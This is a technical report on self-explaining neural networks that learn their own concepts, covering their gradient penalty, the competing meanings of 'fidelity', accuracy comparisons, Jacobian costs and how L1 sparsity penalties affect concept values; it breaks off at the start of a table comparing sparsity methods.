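# Self-explaining neural networks that learn their own concepts, and what sparsity penalties do for their explanations

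## Explaining a prediction through learned concepts

A self-explaining neural network is a classifier that computes a short list of intermediate numbers, bases its prediction on them, and presents them as the explanation. Each number, or concept, should measure how strongly some understandable feature is present in the input, such as a diagonal stroke in a handwritten digit or a rough texture in a medical scan. For every concept, the network also computes a relevance score, which is the concept's weight for a particular class and input. Multiplying the concept by its relevance score gives its contribution, and the contributions add up to the score for the class. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) introduced this design. The network learns the concepts while it learns its task, which saves people a lot of work supplying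 them but leaves open what, if anything, each concept means.

People want explanations because an ordinary trained neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with thousands to billions of adjustable parameters, hardly any of which has a meaning that a person could read off. People still act on the outputs. When a lender in the United States turns down a loan application, the law requires a notice with the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that those reasons must reflect the actual basis of the model's decision, not just sound plausible.

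### After the fact or by design

One way to get an explanation is to take a finished model and apply a separate procedure to it. Researchers call this post-hoc explanation. LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, is a well-known case. To explain one prediction of a complex model f, it looks for a simple model g, for instance a linear one, whose outputs resemble those of f for inputs close to the one in question. As *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) sets out, LIME picks the g that minimises

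L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where L measures the mismatch between f and g in the neighbourhood π, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The user then reads g. But f never used g to decide anything, so the explanation is only as good as the match.

The match can be poor, and some post-hoc methods do not aim for one. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a test in which researchers replaced a network's learned parameters with random ones and found that some explanations stayed the same, so those explanations did not reflect what the network had learned. The advantages of post-hoc methods are that they work on existing models and do not reduce accuracy, since they leave the model unchanged.

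The alternative is to build a model whose explanation is part of its computation. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, define such networks as ones that produce a prediction and its explanation together, without an external explainer. "Ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable by design" all mean roughly the same thing. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in using "interpretable" for models that people can understand as built and "explainable" for black boxes with post-hoc explanations, though many authors use the two words interchangeably.

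If a self-explaining network computes a class score as a sum of contributions, the list of contributions correctly describes the last step of the arithmetic, but the items in the list may not mean anything. Ji and colleagues warn that a separate part of the network for explicit contributions can still learn accidental correlations or tangled interactions between features, unless something in the training prevents it. Most of the work on self-explaining networks is about finding ways to prevent this.

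### Why weights explain, and why pixels do not

The model for all this is the linear model, which statisticians have used for a very long time:

f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ.

Suppose a model scores a tissue image for malignancy as 2 × ruggedness + 1 × irregularity − 3. An image with ruggedness 4 and irregularity 1 scores 8 + 1 − 3 = 6, and ruggedness clearly drove the result. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give three reasons why this counts as an explanation. The features are observable or measurable. Each weight shows whether its feature raises or lowers the score, and how strongly. And because the model simply adds the features' contributions, a reader can judge one feature's effect without knowing the others.

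The gradient of a function at a given input is the list of its slopes there, one for each feature. Each slope is how fast the output changes as that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, and it is the same at every input. In a deep network, the slopes differ from one input to the next, so no single list of weights can describe the network. The 2018 design rests on the idea that a different list for each input might, provided that the list changes slowly enough to behave like slopes around that input.

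A sum is still hard to understand if it has too many terms. Marcinkevičs and Vogt cite Zachary Lipton's argument that a linear model with very many features is no more interpretable in itself than a compact neural network, whereas a person can understand a sparse linear model, one in which most weights are zero. The usual tool for making models sparse is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values in a list of numbers. For the list (3, 0, −4) it is 7. Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. An L1 sparsity penalty adds a multiple of the norm to the loss, which discourages large values and tends to drive some values to zero. Penalizing the number of non-zero entries (two in the example) would be more direct, but Ji and colleagues note that this count is computationally intractable and gives no usable gradient, which neural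 networks need in order to learn.

All of this assumes that the input features mean something to people, and individual pixels don't. A 28-by-28 greyscale image of a digit has 784 inputs, and nobody can interpret a weight on the 412th. People recognise a digit by its strokes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add that pixel-based explanations tend to be noisy, to depend on artefacts too faint to see, and to shift under trivial changes such as adding the same constant to every pixel. Poeta and colleagues stress that even a clean heat map may show which part of an image the network relies on without showing what it detects there.

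So the 2018 model keeps the linear form and replaces the features:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x).

Here h(x) is the concept encoder, the part of the network that turns the input into a small number k of concepts, and θ(x) holds the relevance scores. For example, doctors judge a possible tumour by the ruggedness, irregularity and elongation of the tissue. If h could produce these features as its concepts, the explanation would use the same terms that doctors use.

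### Labelled concepts and learned ones

The most direct way to make h represent ruggedness is to have experts label it in the training images. Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues presented in 2020, take this approach. Every training image has a task label and a set of concept labels, and the loss penalises errors on both. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, use Koh's example of knee X-rays. The network first estimates features a radiologist would look for, such as joint space and bony spurs on the femur, then grades the disease from those estimates alone. A doctor who sees that the network has misjudged the joint space can correct that estimate and see how the grade changes.

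Training on concept labels changes what a network represents, although ordinary networks evidently learn a good deal about the concepts on their own. Poeta and colleagues report that, on a dataset of bird photographs, a network trained to predict the concepts got 97% of them right. A simple linear classifier fitted to the internal activity of an ordinary trained network recovered the concepts with 91% accuracy.

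Training on labelled concepts requires someone to mark every concept in every image. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) add, in *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, that the model can then use only concepts that people thought of beforehand. Labels also do not guarantee that a concept carries only its stated meaning. Poeta and colleagues describe leakage, in which a concept carries extra information about the final label.

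A self-explaining network is trained with labels for the task but not for the concepts, so its designers need another way to constrain what the concepts represent. The standard way is to use an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses the input into a short code, which serves as the concepts in the 2018 model, and the decoder reconstructs the input from that code. The loss grows with the difference between the input and its reconstruction. Because the code is much smaller than the input, the reconstruction can be accurate only if the code keeps most of what distinguishes one input from another.

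This approach scales to any dataset with task labels, but Sinha and Zhang call it low-trust by definition because no one controls what the network learns. Users have to work out for themselves what each concept stands for. Sinha and Zhang cite a network trained on dashboard-camera footage whose concepts mostly picked up the background and missed red lights and stop lights. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) also describes models without concept labels as prone to spurious or irrelevant concepts, but counts it as an advantage that an expert can see the spurious ones and delete them.

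Concepts can come from people or from the data, and in either case the explanation can be produced after the fact or built into the model. *Interpreto* (2025), which describes a software library for explaining language models, treats these two choices as independent. Much recent work looks for learned concepts in networks that are already trained. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) names a common method, the sparse autoencoder. Researchers train it to rebuild a network's internal activity from a code in which few units are active at once, and they read the units as concepts. Such concepts can also be used to build a model that is interpretable by design. *AnyBottle* (2026) starts from a frozen network and a large pool of these concepts, then repeatedly adds the one that best accounts for the current mistakes. According to the paper, earlier methods without labels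 produce lists of concepts that are hard to inspect and larger than any one prediction needs.

*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) presents an image classifier that finds its own concepts and nearly matches the accuracy of black-box models. People in its user study also found the concepts more intuitive than those of earlier methods. The main objection to learned concepts is now that nothing in the task labels ties them to human ideas. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) notes that theorists know conditions under which a network provably recovers the right concepts, such as only one concept being active at a time, but that these conditions might not hold at scale.

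### What to ask of explanations and of concepts

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set out two lists of requirements, one for explanations in general and one for the concepts that a network learns.

| Requirement | What it asks | How the 2018 model pursues it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit explanations | A person can understand them at once | A few concepts in place of many pixels |
| Faithful explanations | Relevance scores match the true importance of the concepts | A prediction that is a sum of contributions, with a gradient penalty |
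| Stable explanations | Similar inputs receive similar explanations | The same gradient penalty, which makes relevance scores behave like local slopes |
| Concepts that preserve information | The concepts keep what matters about the input | An autoencoder |
| Diverse concepts | A few non-overlapping concepts can represent each input | A sparsity penalty |
| Grounded concepts | Each concept has an immediate human meaning | Prototype images, the training examples that activate a concept most strongly |

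The researchers offered the second list as a reasonable minimum and conceded that learning interpretable concepts remains an ill-defined problem. This is because a network can preserve information and still be unreadable. An autoencoder, for example, could store nearly everything about a digit in five numbers, none of which corresponds to a stroke. Grounding is the weakest item on the list because prototype images are chosen after training and don't change the concept. They help only if the concept already follows something a person would recognise. In the digit experiment, the prototype images for one concept were largely 7s with a diagonal stroke. The researchers interpreted the concept as "diagonal stroke", but "7" would have fitted many of the same images.

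Diversity requires both that few concepts be needed for any given input and that the concepts not overlap. A network could meet only the first requirement by describing each image with two concepts that are always active together and mean the same thing, or only the second by describing each image with twenty distinct concepts.

### The trouble with "fidelity"

The word "fidelity" has largely unrelated meanings in different papers. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use it for their first requirement, that concepts preserve the relevant information in the input.

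Elsewhere in the field, fidelity usually describes the relation between an explanation and a model. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines it as agreement with the mechanisms the model used, and gives "faithfulness" as another name for it. Shanklin and colleagues also treat the two words as synonyms. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* defines fidelity more loosely, as how well an explanation approximates the model's predictions. The two definitions differ because a stand-in model can reproduce the outputs while relying on other features. Agreeing on a definition doesn't settle how to measure fidelity either. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

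Sinha and colleagues use "concept fidelity" in yet another sense, for the degree to which two inputs of the same class share concepts. They divide the number of concepts that both inputs have by the number that at least one of them has. If one picture of a cat activates concepts 1, 2, 3 and 5 and another activates 2, 3 and 7, they share two of the five concepts, so the score is 0.4. This calculation doesn't involve an explanation or measure what the concepts preserve. A network with one concept per class, active only for that class, would score a perfect 1 and explain nothing. Poeta and colleagues also describe a model with a "fidelity loss", which keeps the predictions of two classifiers in the same network close together.

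This report uses plainer names to distinguish three properties. Information preservation means the concepts keep what matters about the input. Faithfulness means the explanation matches what the model computes and uses. Same-class consistency is the share of active concepts that two inputs of the same class have in common.

In the 2018 scheme, the sparsity penalty is meant only to make the concepts diverse. Sinha and colleagues, looking back at the scheme, mention a second purpose, which is to select representative concepts that recur across many inputs of a class and matter to the prediction. Both are a lot to expect of a term that depends only on how large some numbers are. Can it keep two concepts from representing the same thing, or favour the ones that matter for a class? Does it work against the autoencoder, which requires the concepts to carry information? Does shortening the list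 of active concepts also make an explanation more recognisable, faithful or stable?

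## How the network computes a prediction and its explanation

Suppose a network for handwritten digits has three concepts. For one image the concept encoder outputs 0.9, 0 and 0.4, and the relevance scores for the class "7" are 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5. The class score is the sum of the contributions:

2.0 × 0.9 + (−1.0) × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.8 + 0 + 0.2 = 2.0.

The image therefore scores 2.0 for "7", with 1.8 from the first concept and 0.2 from the third. The network repeats the sum for the other nine digits, using the same concept values and new relevance scores, and predicts the digit with the highest score.

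Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola built this design from a linear model by relaxing one part at a time. Each step makes the model more flexible but removes something that made the linear model readable, so each step needs a constraint to compensate.

### Letting the weights vary

The first step is to let the linear model's weights depend on the input:

f(x) = θ₁(x)x₁ + θ₂(x)x₂ + … + θₙ(x)xₙ,

where a neural network computes θ(x). Statisticians had a version of this long before. In the varying-coefficient models that Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1993, the weight on each feature is a smooth function of some other variable, the "effect modifier". The weight on a drug's dose might change with the patient's age, for instance. Marcinkevičs and Vogt point out that in the 2018 model the features themselves act as the effect modifiers. Others have made the same move from the statistical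 side. *A tree-based varying coefficient model* (2024) describes LocalGLMnet, which uses a neural network for the coefficient functions, and proposes boosted decision trees as an alternative that is easier to interpret and often faster to train.

The 2018 model's closest predecessor among neural networks was described in *Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017). *Contextual Explanation Networks* predicted whether households were poor from satellite images and survey data. A network turned the satellite image into the weights of a linear model, which then scored the survey answers. The same answers could therefore get different weights in a city and in the countryside. People had chosen the survey variables, so every term in the linear model's sum already had a meaning.

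However, weights that can vary freely with the input don't reliably explain a prediction. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + 3x₂. At the point (2, 4), the weights (1, 3) give the correct answer, 14, but so do the weights (7, 0). A network that outputs (x₁ + 3x₂)/x₁ as the first weight and 0 as the second will be right wherever x₁ isn't zero. The training loss compares only predictions with labels, so it is the same for both sets of weights. Someone reading the weights (7, 0) would conclude that the second feature is irrelevant, when its true weight is three times that of the first.

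This also happens in practice. Hammer and colleagues trained a model of a type introduced in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Networks for Tabular Data* (2023), in which a network generates a separate linear model for each row of a table. The data followed y = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus noise. At the test point they examined, the true slopes were 0.67 and 0.90, but the network's weights were −0.005 and 0.009. Almost all of the prediction came from the intercept, which the network could also vary. The mean squared error on test data was 0.0115, close to the 0.01 that the noise made unavoidable, yet according to the weights neither feature mattered. An L1 penalty on the weights helped shrink them to near zero. This is one point from one training run, but it shows that accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate weights.

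An intercept is a weight on a feature that always equals 1, so the collapsed network is a real example of a problem that can also affect models with learned concepts. If the encoder output (1, 1, 1) for every image, relevance scores of (2, 0, 0) would give a class score of 2.0, and so would (0.5, 0.5, 1.0) or any other three numbers that sum to 2. The relevance network would be the entire classifier, and the contributions would be an arbitrary division of its output.

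Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's remedy is to require that the weights at an input x₀ match the slopes of the prediction around it:

∇ₓf(x) ≈ θ(x₀) for all x near x₀.

Here ∇ₓf is the gradient of f with respect to the inputs. In the example with y = x₁ + 3x₂, the slopes are 1 and 3 everywhere, so the weights (1, 3) meet the requirement and (7, 0) don't.

### Concepts and their contributions

The next step replaces the raw features x with concepts h(x). These can be learned, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also allow sums over chosen groups of inputs, expert-designed filters, or distances to stored examples. Setting h(x) = x brings back the raw features.

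A classifier with several classes needs a relevance score for every combination of concept and class. *C-SENN* (2022), which describes a later variant of the model, writes θ(x) as a table with one row per concept and one column per class. With five concepts and ten digits, each image has 50 relevance scores. The explanation normally shows only the column for the predicted class.

Formally, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define the explanation as the set of pairs (hᵢ(x), θᵢ(x)). It is tempting to look only at the relevance scores, but these can mislead. In the running example, the second concept has a relevance score of −1.0, which looks like substantial evidence against "7". The concept is absent from the image, though, so it takes nothing off the score:

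| Concept | Value h | Relevance score θ | Contribution θ × h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Class score | | | 2.0 |

The sign of a relevance score can mislead too. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a blog post by one of four students who re-implemented the model from scratch, notes that a positive relevance score lowers the class score if the concept's value is negative. The size of a relevance score also depends on the scale of the concept's values, which is arbitrary. If the encoder's values for concept 1 were ten times as large and its relevance score a tenth as large, the concept's contribution would still be 1.8 and the predictions would stay the same, but the relevance score would drop from 2.0 to 0.2, and concept 1 would seem to matter less than concept 3.

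The contributions are also partly arbitrary, because they measure each concept against zero. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) instead measures each feature against its average in the training data. Suppose the three concepts average 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4. The contributions become 2.0 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.2, −1.0 × (0 − 0.3) = 0.3, and 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.4) = 0, and the remaining 1.5 of the class score goes into a baseline. Now the absence of concept 2 is the main reason for the prediction. Both versions are correct and add up to 2.0, but measuring against zero explains the whole score, while measuring against the average explains what sets this image apart from the average image. The 2018 model uses zero, which makes most sense if a value of zero means that the concept is absent.

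### The general form and its five conditions

The last step replaces the sum with a more general aggregator g:

f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x)).

Writing zᵢ for the contribution θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call f a self-explaining model if it meets five conditions:

1. g is monotone and completely additively separable.
2. g never falls when a contribution rises, that is, ∂g/∂zᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.
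3. θ is "locally difference-bounded" by h.
4. Each hᵢ(x) is an interpretable representation of x.
5. k, the number of concepts, is small.

"Additively separable" means that g is a sum of functions, one for each contribution: g = u₁(z₁) + … + uₖ(zₖ). This excludes an aggregator such as z₁ × z₂, where the effect of the first contribution depends on the second. The second condition ensures that a positive contribution counts in favour of the class. Without it, g could flip the sign, and the explanation would present a contribution that lowered the class's score as evidence for that class.

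A plain sum meets both conditions, as does a weighted sum with positive weights. But so does z₁³ + z₂³ + z₃³, which turns contributions of 1.8 and 0.2 into about 5.8 and 0.008, so the first goes from 9 times the second to 729 times. The formal conditions therefore don't guarantee that g preserves the relative size of the contributions, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask for earlier in the paper. This gap has had no practical effect because they used the plain sum in all their experiments, as the blog post notes.

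Additivity is also a weaker property here than in older additive models. In a generalised additive model, which Hastie and Tibshirani also introduced, each term depends on only one feature, so a reader can plot that feature's effect on its own. In a self-explaining network, the term θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) depends on the whole input through θᵢ. Two concepts can therefore interact strongly, with one changing the other's relevance score, but the explanation for a single image is still a sum that doesn't show the interaction.

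The third condition limits how freely the relevance scores can change. It requires that for every input x₀ there be a distance δ > 0 and a number L such that

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ whenever ‖x − x₀‖ < δ.

The double bars denote the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose L = 5 at the example image, and a slightly blurred copy has the concept values (0.88, 0, 0.41). The concepts have changed by about 0.022, so the relevance scores may change by at most 0.11. The bound uses changes in the concepts rather than the pixels because the model is supposed to be linear in the concepts. L may differ between inputs because real data tend to lie on irregular shapes within the space of all possible inputs, and a single bound for the whole space could be too strict.

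If a nearby image has exactly the same concept values as x₀, the right-hand side is zero however large L is, so the relevance scores must also be the same. Near any given image, θ therefore must not depend on details that the concepts leave out. In theory, this solves the problem of the constant encoder, at least locally, because concepts that never change force the relevance scores to stay constant within each neighbourhood.

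The fourth and fifth conditions have no formula. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola let the application determine which concepts are suitable and how many are too many. An ordinary classifier can meet the other four conditions without meeting the fourth, which requires the concepts to mean something to people. Suppose its last hidden layer has ten units and its output layer is linear. The sum satisfies the first two conditions, the output layer's fixed weights satisfy the third with L = 0, and ten units are few enough to satisfy the fifth.

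### Deriving the gradient penalty

Training needs a number to reduce, so the researchers turned the third condition into a penalty. They began by asking how f would behave if the relevance scores really were constants. The prediction would then depend on x only through the concepts z = h(x), and the chain rule would give

∇ₓf = ∇_z f · J(x).

J(x) is the Jacobian of the encoder, a table of slopes with one row for each concept and one column for each input. Its entries tell how fast each concept changes as each pixel gets brighter. ∇_z f is the list of slopes of the prediction with respect to the concepts, and this is what θ(x) ought to equal. It is hard to enforce that directly because the actual network computes f from x, and θ depends on x as well. But the other two quantities in the equation are available, so the researchers put θ(x) in the place of ∇_z f and penalised the mismatch:

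L_θ = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖.

For each pixel, the product θ(x)ᵀJ(x) gives the slope that the relevance scores predict. Suppose brightening one pixel raises concept 1 at a rate of 0.1 and concept 3 at a rate of 0.2, and leaves concept 2 unchanged. With relevance scores of 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, the class score should rise at a rate of 2.0 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. If it rises at 0.8 instead, the missing 0.5 must come from the relevance scores changing with the pixel. The penalty combines these gaps across all pixels. In the example from Hammer and colleagues, where the concepts are the raw features, the weights (7, 0) have gaps of −6 and 3, which give a penalty of about 6.7, and the weights (1, 3) have a penalty of zero.

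When g is a sum, the product rule of calculus shows exactly what is left over:

∇ₓf = Σ θᵢ∇hᵢ + Σ hᵢ∇θᵢ, and therefore L_θ = ‖Σ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x)‖.

So the penalty measures how fast the relevance scores change, with each change weighted by the value of its concept. A concept with value zero drops out of the sum, so in the running example the relevance score of concept 2 could vary sharply around the image without increasing the penalty. Changes can also cancel. If the first relevance score rises by 0.4 while the third falls by 0.9, the weighted changes are 0.9 × 0.4 and 0.4 × (−0.9), which add up to zero. The penalty allows such a swing between nearby images with the same concept values, but Condition 3 would not. The penalty is stricter in another respect, because Condition 3 lets relevance scores change steadily with the concepts at any finite rate, while the penalty generally pushes that rate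 down.

### The full loss

The complete training loss has three terms:

L_y(f(x), y) + λ L_θ(f) + ξ L_h(x, x̂).

L_y is the classification loss, which compares the prediction with the correct label y. L_θ is the gradient penalty, and λ sets its strength. L_h compares the input x with x̂, the decoder's reconstruction of x from the concepts, and ξ sets its weight. The sparsity term has no separate symbol because the blog post includes it in L_h. All the networks train together, so the encoder has to learn concepts that are useful for both classification and reconstruction.

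The last two terms both discourage a constant encoder. If the concepts never change, the Jacobian is zero and the gradient penalty becomes ‖∇ₓf‖, which pushes the class scores to be flat around every training image. A network could still classify by keeping the scores flat near the training images and changing them sharply in the empty space between classes. The reconstruction term discourages a constant encoder more strongly, because a decoder that always receives the same code always produces the same image.

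Neither term rules out a subtler version of the problem. The encoder could encode the image accurately while the relevance network determines the class, producing one set of scores for everything that looks like a 7 and another for everything that looks like a 2. Al-Shedivat and colleagues had identified this failure in their own model. When the context alone is enough to predict the label, the network can learn one set of weights per class and ignore the features those weights multiply. On their toy dataset with two classes, the trained network produced two linear models and used each for the points of a single class.

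Their solution was an extra term in the loss that keeps the label hard to guess from the weights alone. It rewards a high conditional entropy H(Y | θ), which is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the label Y once the weights are known. They proved that if this uncertainty is at least δ and the model's error rate is at most ε, then

(accuracy with the features) − (accuracy from the weights alone) ≥ (δ − 1)/log₂(number of classes) − ε.

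With ten classes, δ can reach 3.32 bits, and the guarantee can be as high as 0.70 − ε. With two classes, δ cannot exceed 1 bit, so the right-hand side is never above zero and guarantees nothing, although the extra term did repair the two-class toy example. The 2018 loss has no comparable term and relies on the relevance scores changing slowly, but slowly changing scores can still carry information about the class.

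### Network sizes and accuracy

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used small networks and gave the relevance network most of the capacity so that the model would remain powerful even when the concepts are just the raw inputs.

| Data | Concept encoder h | Relevance network θ |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS and other tables | None: h(x) = x | Fully connected layers of 10, 5, 5 and 1 units |
| MNIST digits | Convolutional layers with 10 and 20 filters, then k outputs | Same convolutional layers, then 10k outputs |
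| CIFAR10 photographs | Same as for MNIST | Convolutional layers with 64, 128, 256, 512 and 512 filters, then layers of 256 and 128 units and 10k outputs |

On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a shallow encoder supplies the concepts and a much deeper relevance network computes their weights. People can look at prototype images to get an idea of what a concept stands for, but they have nothing similar for the relevance network. They can see from the explanation that concept 1 had a weight of 2.0, but not why.

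The COMPAS data contain personal details of criminal defendants, labelled with risk scores from a company's proprietary algorithm. The self-explaining network reached 82.02% accuracy on the test set, against 78.54% for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. Both figures are fairly low, which the researchers attribute to people with identical features having different labels. The gain of about 3.5 points shows the benefit of letting weights depend on the input, but not of learning concepts, because the COMPAS model has no learned concepts.

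The model with learned concepts classified 99.03% of MNIST digits correctly in the version that produced the published explanations. On CIFAR10 it reached 78.56% accuracy, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered on par with regularised models of that size. The students who re-implemented the design obtained similar accuracies on COMPAS and MNIST but cautioned that both datasets are too easy to show that such models can compete with the best black boxes.

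Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020), in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, ran a more demanding comparison. They trained self-explaining networks and plain networks on four image datasets, four times each, with these average accuracies:

| Dataset | Self-explaining network | Plain network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 84.2% | 90.4% |
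| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 77.8% | 84.7% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 85.5% | 85.3% |

Their CIFAR10 result for the self-explaining network is close to the original 2018 figure, which supports it. The claim that interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy is less well supported, because the network lost six or seven points on two of the datasets, though it lost none on QuickDraw. The comparison doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the gradient penalty, the narrow set of concepts or the choice of architecture.

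### The cost of the Jacobian

The gradient penalty takes a lot of memory and computing time. The Jacobian contains a slope for every pair of concept and input, and it is different for every image. With five concepts, a 28-by-28 digit needs 3,920 slopes, while a 224-by-224 colour photograph needs 752,640. Training also has to compute how each slope changes with the network's parameters, which means taking derivatives of derivatives. Hammer and colleagues give the memory and computing time as a main reason to avoid the exact penalty. They add that slopes at a single point can reflect small, noisy fluctuations in the network more than any real trend in the data.

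Sawada and Nakamura (2022) report in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* that they could not run the original design on a 32-gigabyte graphics processor for photographs of birds or driving scenes, so they had the encoder and the relevance network share their early layers. If u(x) is the output of the shared layers, then both ∇ₓf and the Jacobian of the concepts contain the derivatives of u with respect to x as a common factor. They dropped that factor, so the penalty needs only derivatives with respect to u, which is much shorter than x. This shrank the Jacobian to 1.4% of its original size for the birds and to 0.07% for the driving scenes. They also replaced the decoder with a smaller network that predicts whether a set of concepts and a set of shared features come from the same image.

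The change weakens the guarantee somewhat, because the relevance scores now have to behave like slopes with respect to the shared features, and a small change in the pixels can still cause a large change in those features. In return, the design can use large pretrained networks for the shared layers. On the bird images, which cover 200 species, the modified model misclassified 19.1% of the test set, about the same as the 19.9% for a concept bottleneck model trained on 112 labelled concepts. But it used 256 concepts, with half of them active at a time, which is hardly a small number.

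For *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues had already trained a self-explaining network with ten concepts on large images, in this case knee X-rays. They first replaced its small networks with ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers.

Hammer and colleagues avoid computing the Jacobian. For each training example, they pick a random neighbour with the same label, or a similar value if the target is a number, and create an artificial point on the line between the two. They use the original example's weights to predict the output at the new point, and penalise the squared difference between this prediction and the network's actual output there. This penalty tests whether the weights work across a neighbourhood. In the experiment where the weights had collapsed to almost nothing, it brought them to 0.66 and 0.91, against true slopes of 0.67 and 0.90, and the test error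 barely changed. On seven real tabular datasets, it raised the average AUROC, a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, from 0.808 to 0.818. Plain logistic regression averaged 0.820 on the same datasets, so the case for input-dependent weights is weak on these data.

Parekh and colleagues instead give each concept one fixed weight per class. Their model needs no gradient penalty, because fixed weights are already the slopes. An unrestricted network makes the predictions, and a second network, built on its hidden layers, is trained to reproduce them through concepts. On CIFAR10 the unrestricted network reached 84.5% accuracy, almost the same as a plain one. The second network chose the same class as the unrestricted one for 93.2% of the images, so for about one image in fifteen the explanation supports a different class from the one predicted. Parekh and colleagues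 note that the second network could make the predictions itself, and its accuracy of 84.0% suggests that this would lower accuracy only slightly.

For tables, Eisenberg and colleagues fit new weights for every prediction. A large pretrained model finds training rows similar to the input, and a sparse linear regression on those rows adjusts a linear model that all predictions share. Because the weights must fit a group of similar rows, far fewer arbitrary solutions like (7, 0) are possible. Across 386 evaluations, the method came within 1.1 percentage points of the pretrained model's accuracy. The features' contributions add up exactly to each class score, but Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that these contributions don't show how the features influenced the choice of similar rows or the fitted weights.

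## What a sparsity penalty does, and where it can be applied

An L1 penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every value and sets any value smaller than that amount to zero. To see why, take one concept whose value would be a without the penalty, and suppose that moving it to another value z costs ½(z − a)². With a penalty of strength t, training has to minimise

½(z − a)² + t|z|.

Let a = 0.9 and t = 0.4. For positive z, the slope of this expression is z − 0.9 + 0.4, which is zero at z = 0.5, so the minimum is there. Now let a = 0.3. For positive z the slope is z + 0.1, so the expression rises to the right of zero. For negative z the slope is z − 0.7, so the expression also rises to the left. The minimum is at exactly 0. The general rule, which statisticians call soft thresholding, is

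z = sign(a) × max(|a| − t, 0).

A penalty on the square of the value never turns a nonzero value into zero. With ½tz² in place of t|z|, the two results are 0.64 and 0.21. The slope of the squared penalty shrinks toward zero as the value does, while the slope of the L1 penalty stays at t until the value reaches zero.

The same steady slope also has an unwanted effect called shrinkage, which lowers the surviving concept from 0.9 to 0.5. Thompson, Dezfouli and Kohn (2023), in *The Contextual Lasso*, note that this bias towards zero helps when data are scarce or noisy and tends to hurt otherwise. They reduce it with a "relaxed" fit, which averages the shrunken values with values refitted without the penalty. An equal mix would bring 0.5 back to 0.7 and leave the zero unchanged.

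### Why deep encoders rarely output exact zeros

The calculation above treats z as a number that training can set freely. In a deep encoder, however, the last layer computes each concept as a weighted sum, using the same weights for every image. A concept is exactly zero only if the terms of its sum cancel exactly, and weights that make them cancel for one image generally won't do so for the next. Gradient descent also moves in steps of finite size, so a value near zero tends to jump past zero instead of landing on it. The penalty therefore produces many small nonzero values, such as 0.003, and someone has to decide which of them count as absent. In the 2018 paper's summary of its image networks, the encoder ends with an ordinary fully connected layer, and the summary lists no later step that would create zeros.

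The usual solution is a rectifier, which replaces every negative number with zero. A concept is then off whenever its sum is negative, so the L1 penalty only has to push the sum below zero to turn it off. A rectifier that first subtracts 0.4 performs soft thresholding on positive values. But when an image gives a unit a negative sum, the rectifier's slope is zero, so that image no longer affects the unit's weights. A unit with a negative sum for every training image gets stuck at zero. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) lists such "dead" units and shrinkage as the known drawbacks of the L1 penalty in sparse autoencoders.

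### Counting, top-k and masks

A penalty that added a fixed amount for each non-zero value would not cause shrinkage. Suppose the amount is 0.08. Setting a value of 0.9 to zero would add ½ × 0.9² = 0.405 to the error, which is more than 0.08, so the value stays at 0.9. Setting 0.3 to zero would add only 0.045, so it becomes zero. Because this penalty counts non-zero values, it has no usable gradient, so designers use other methods.

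| Method | What 0.9 and 0.3 become | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
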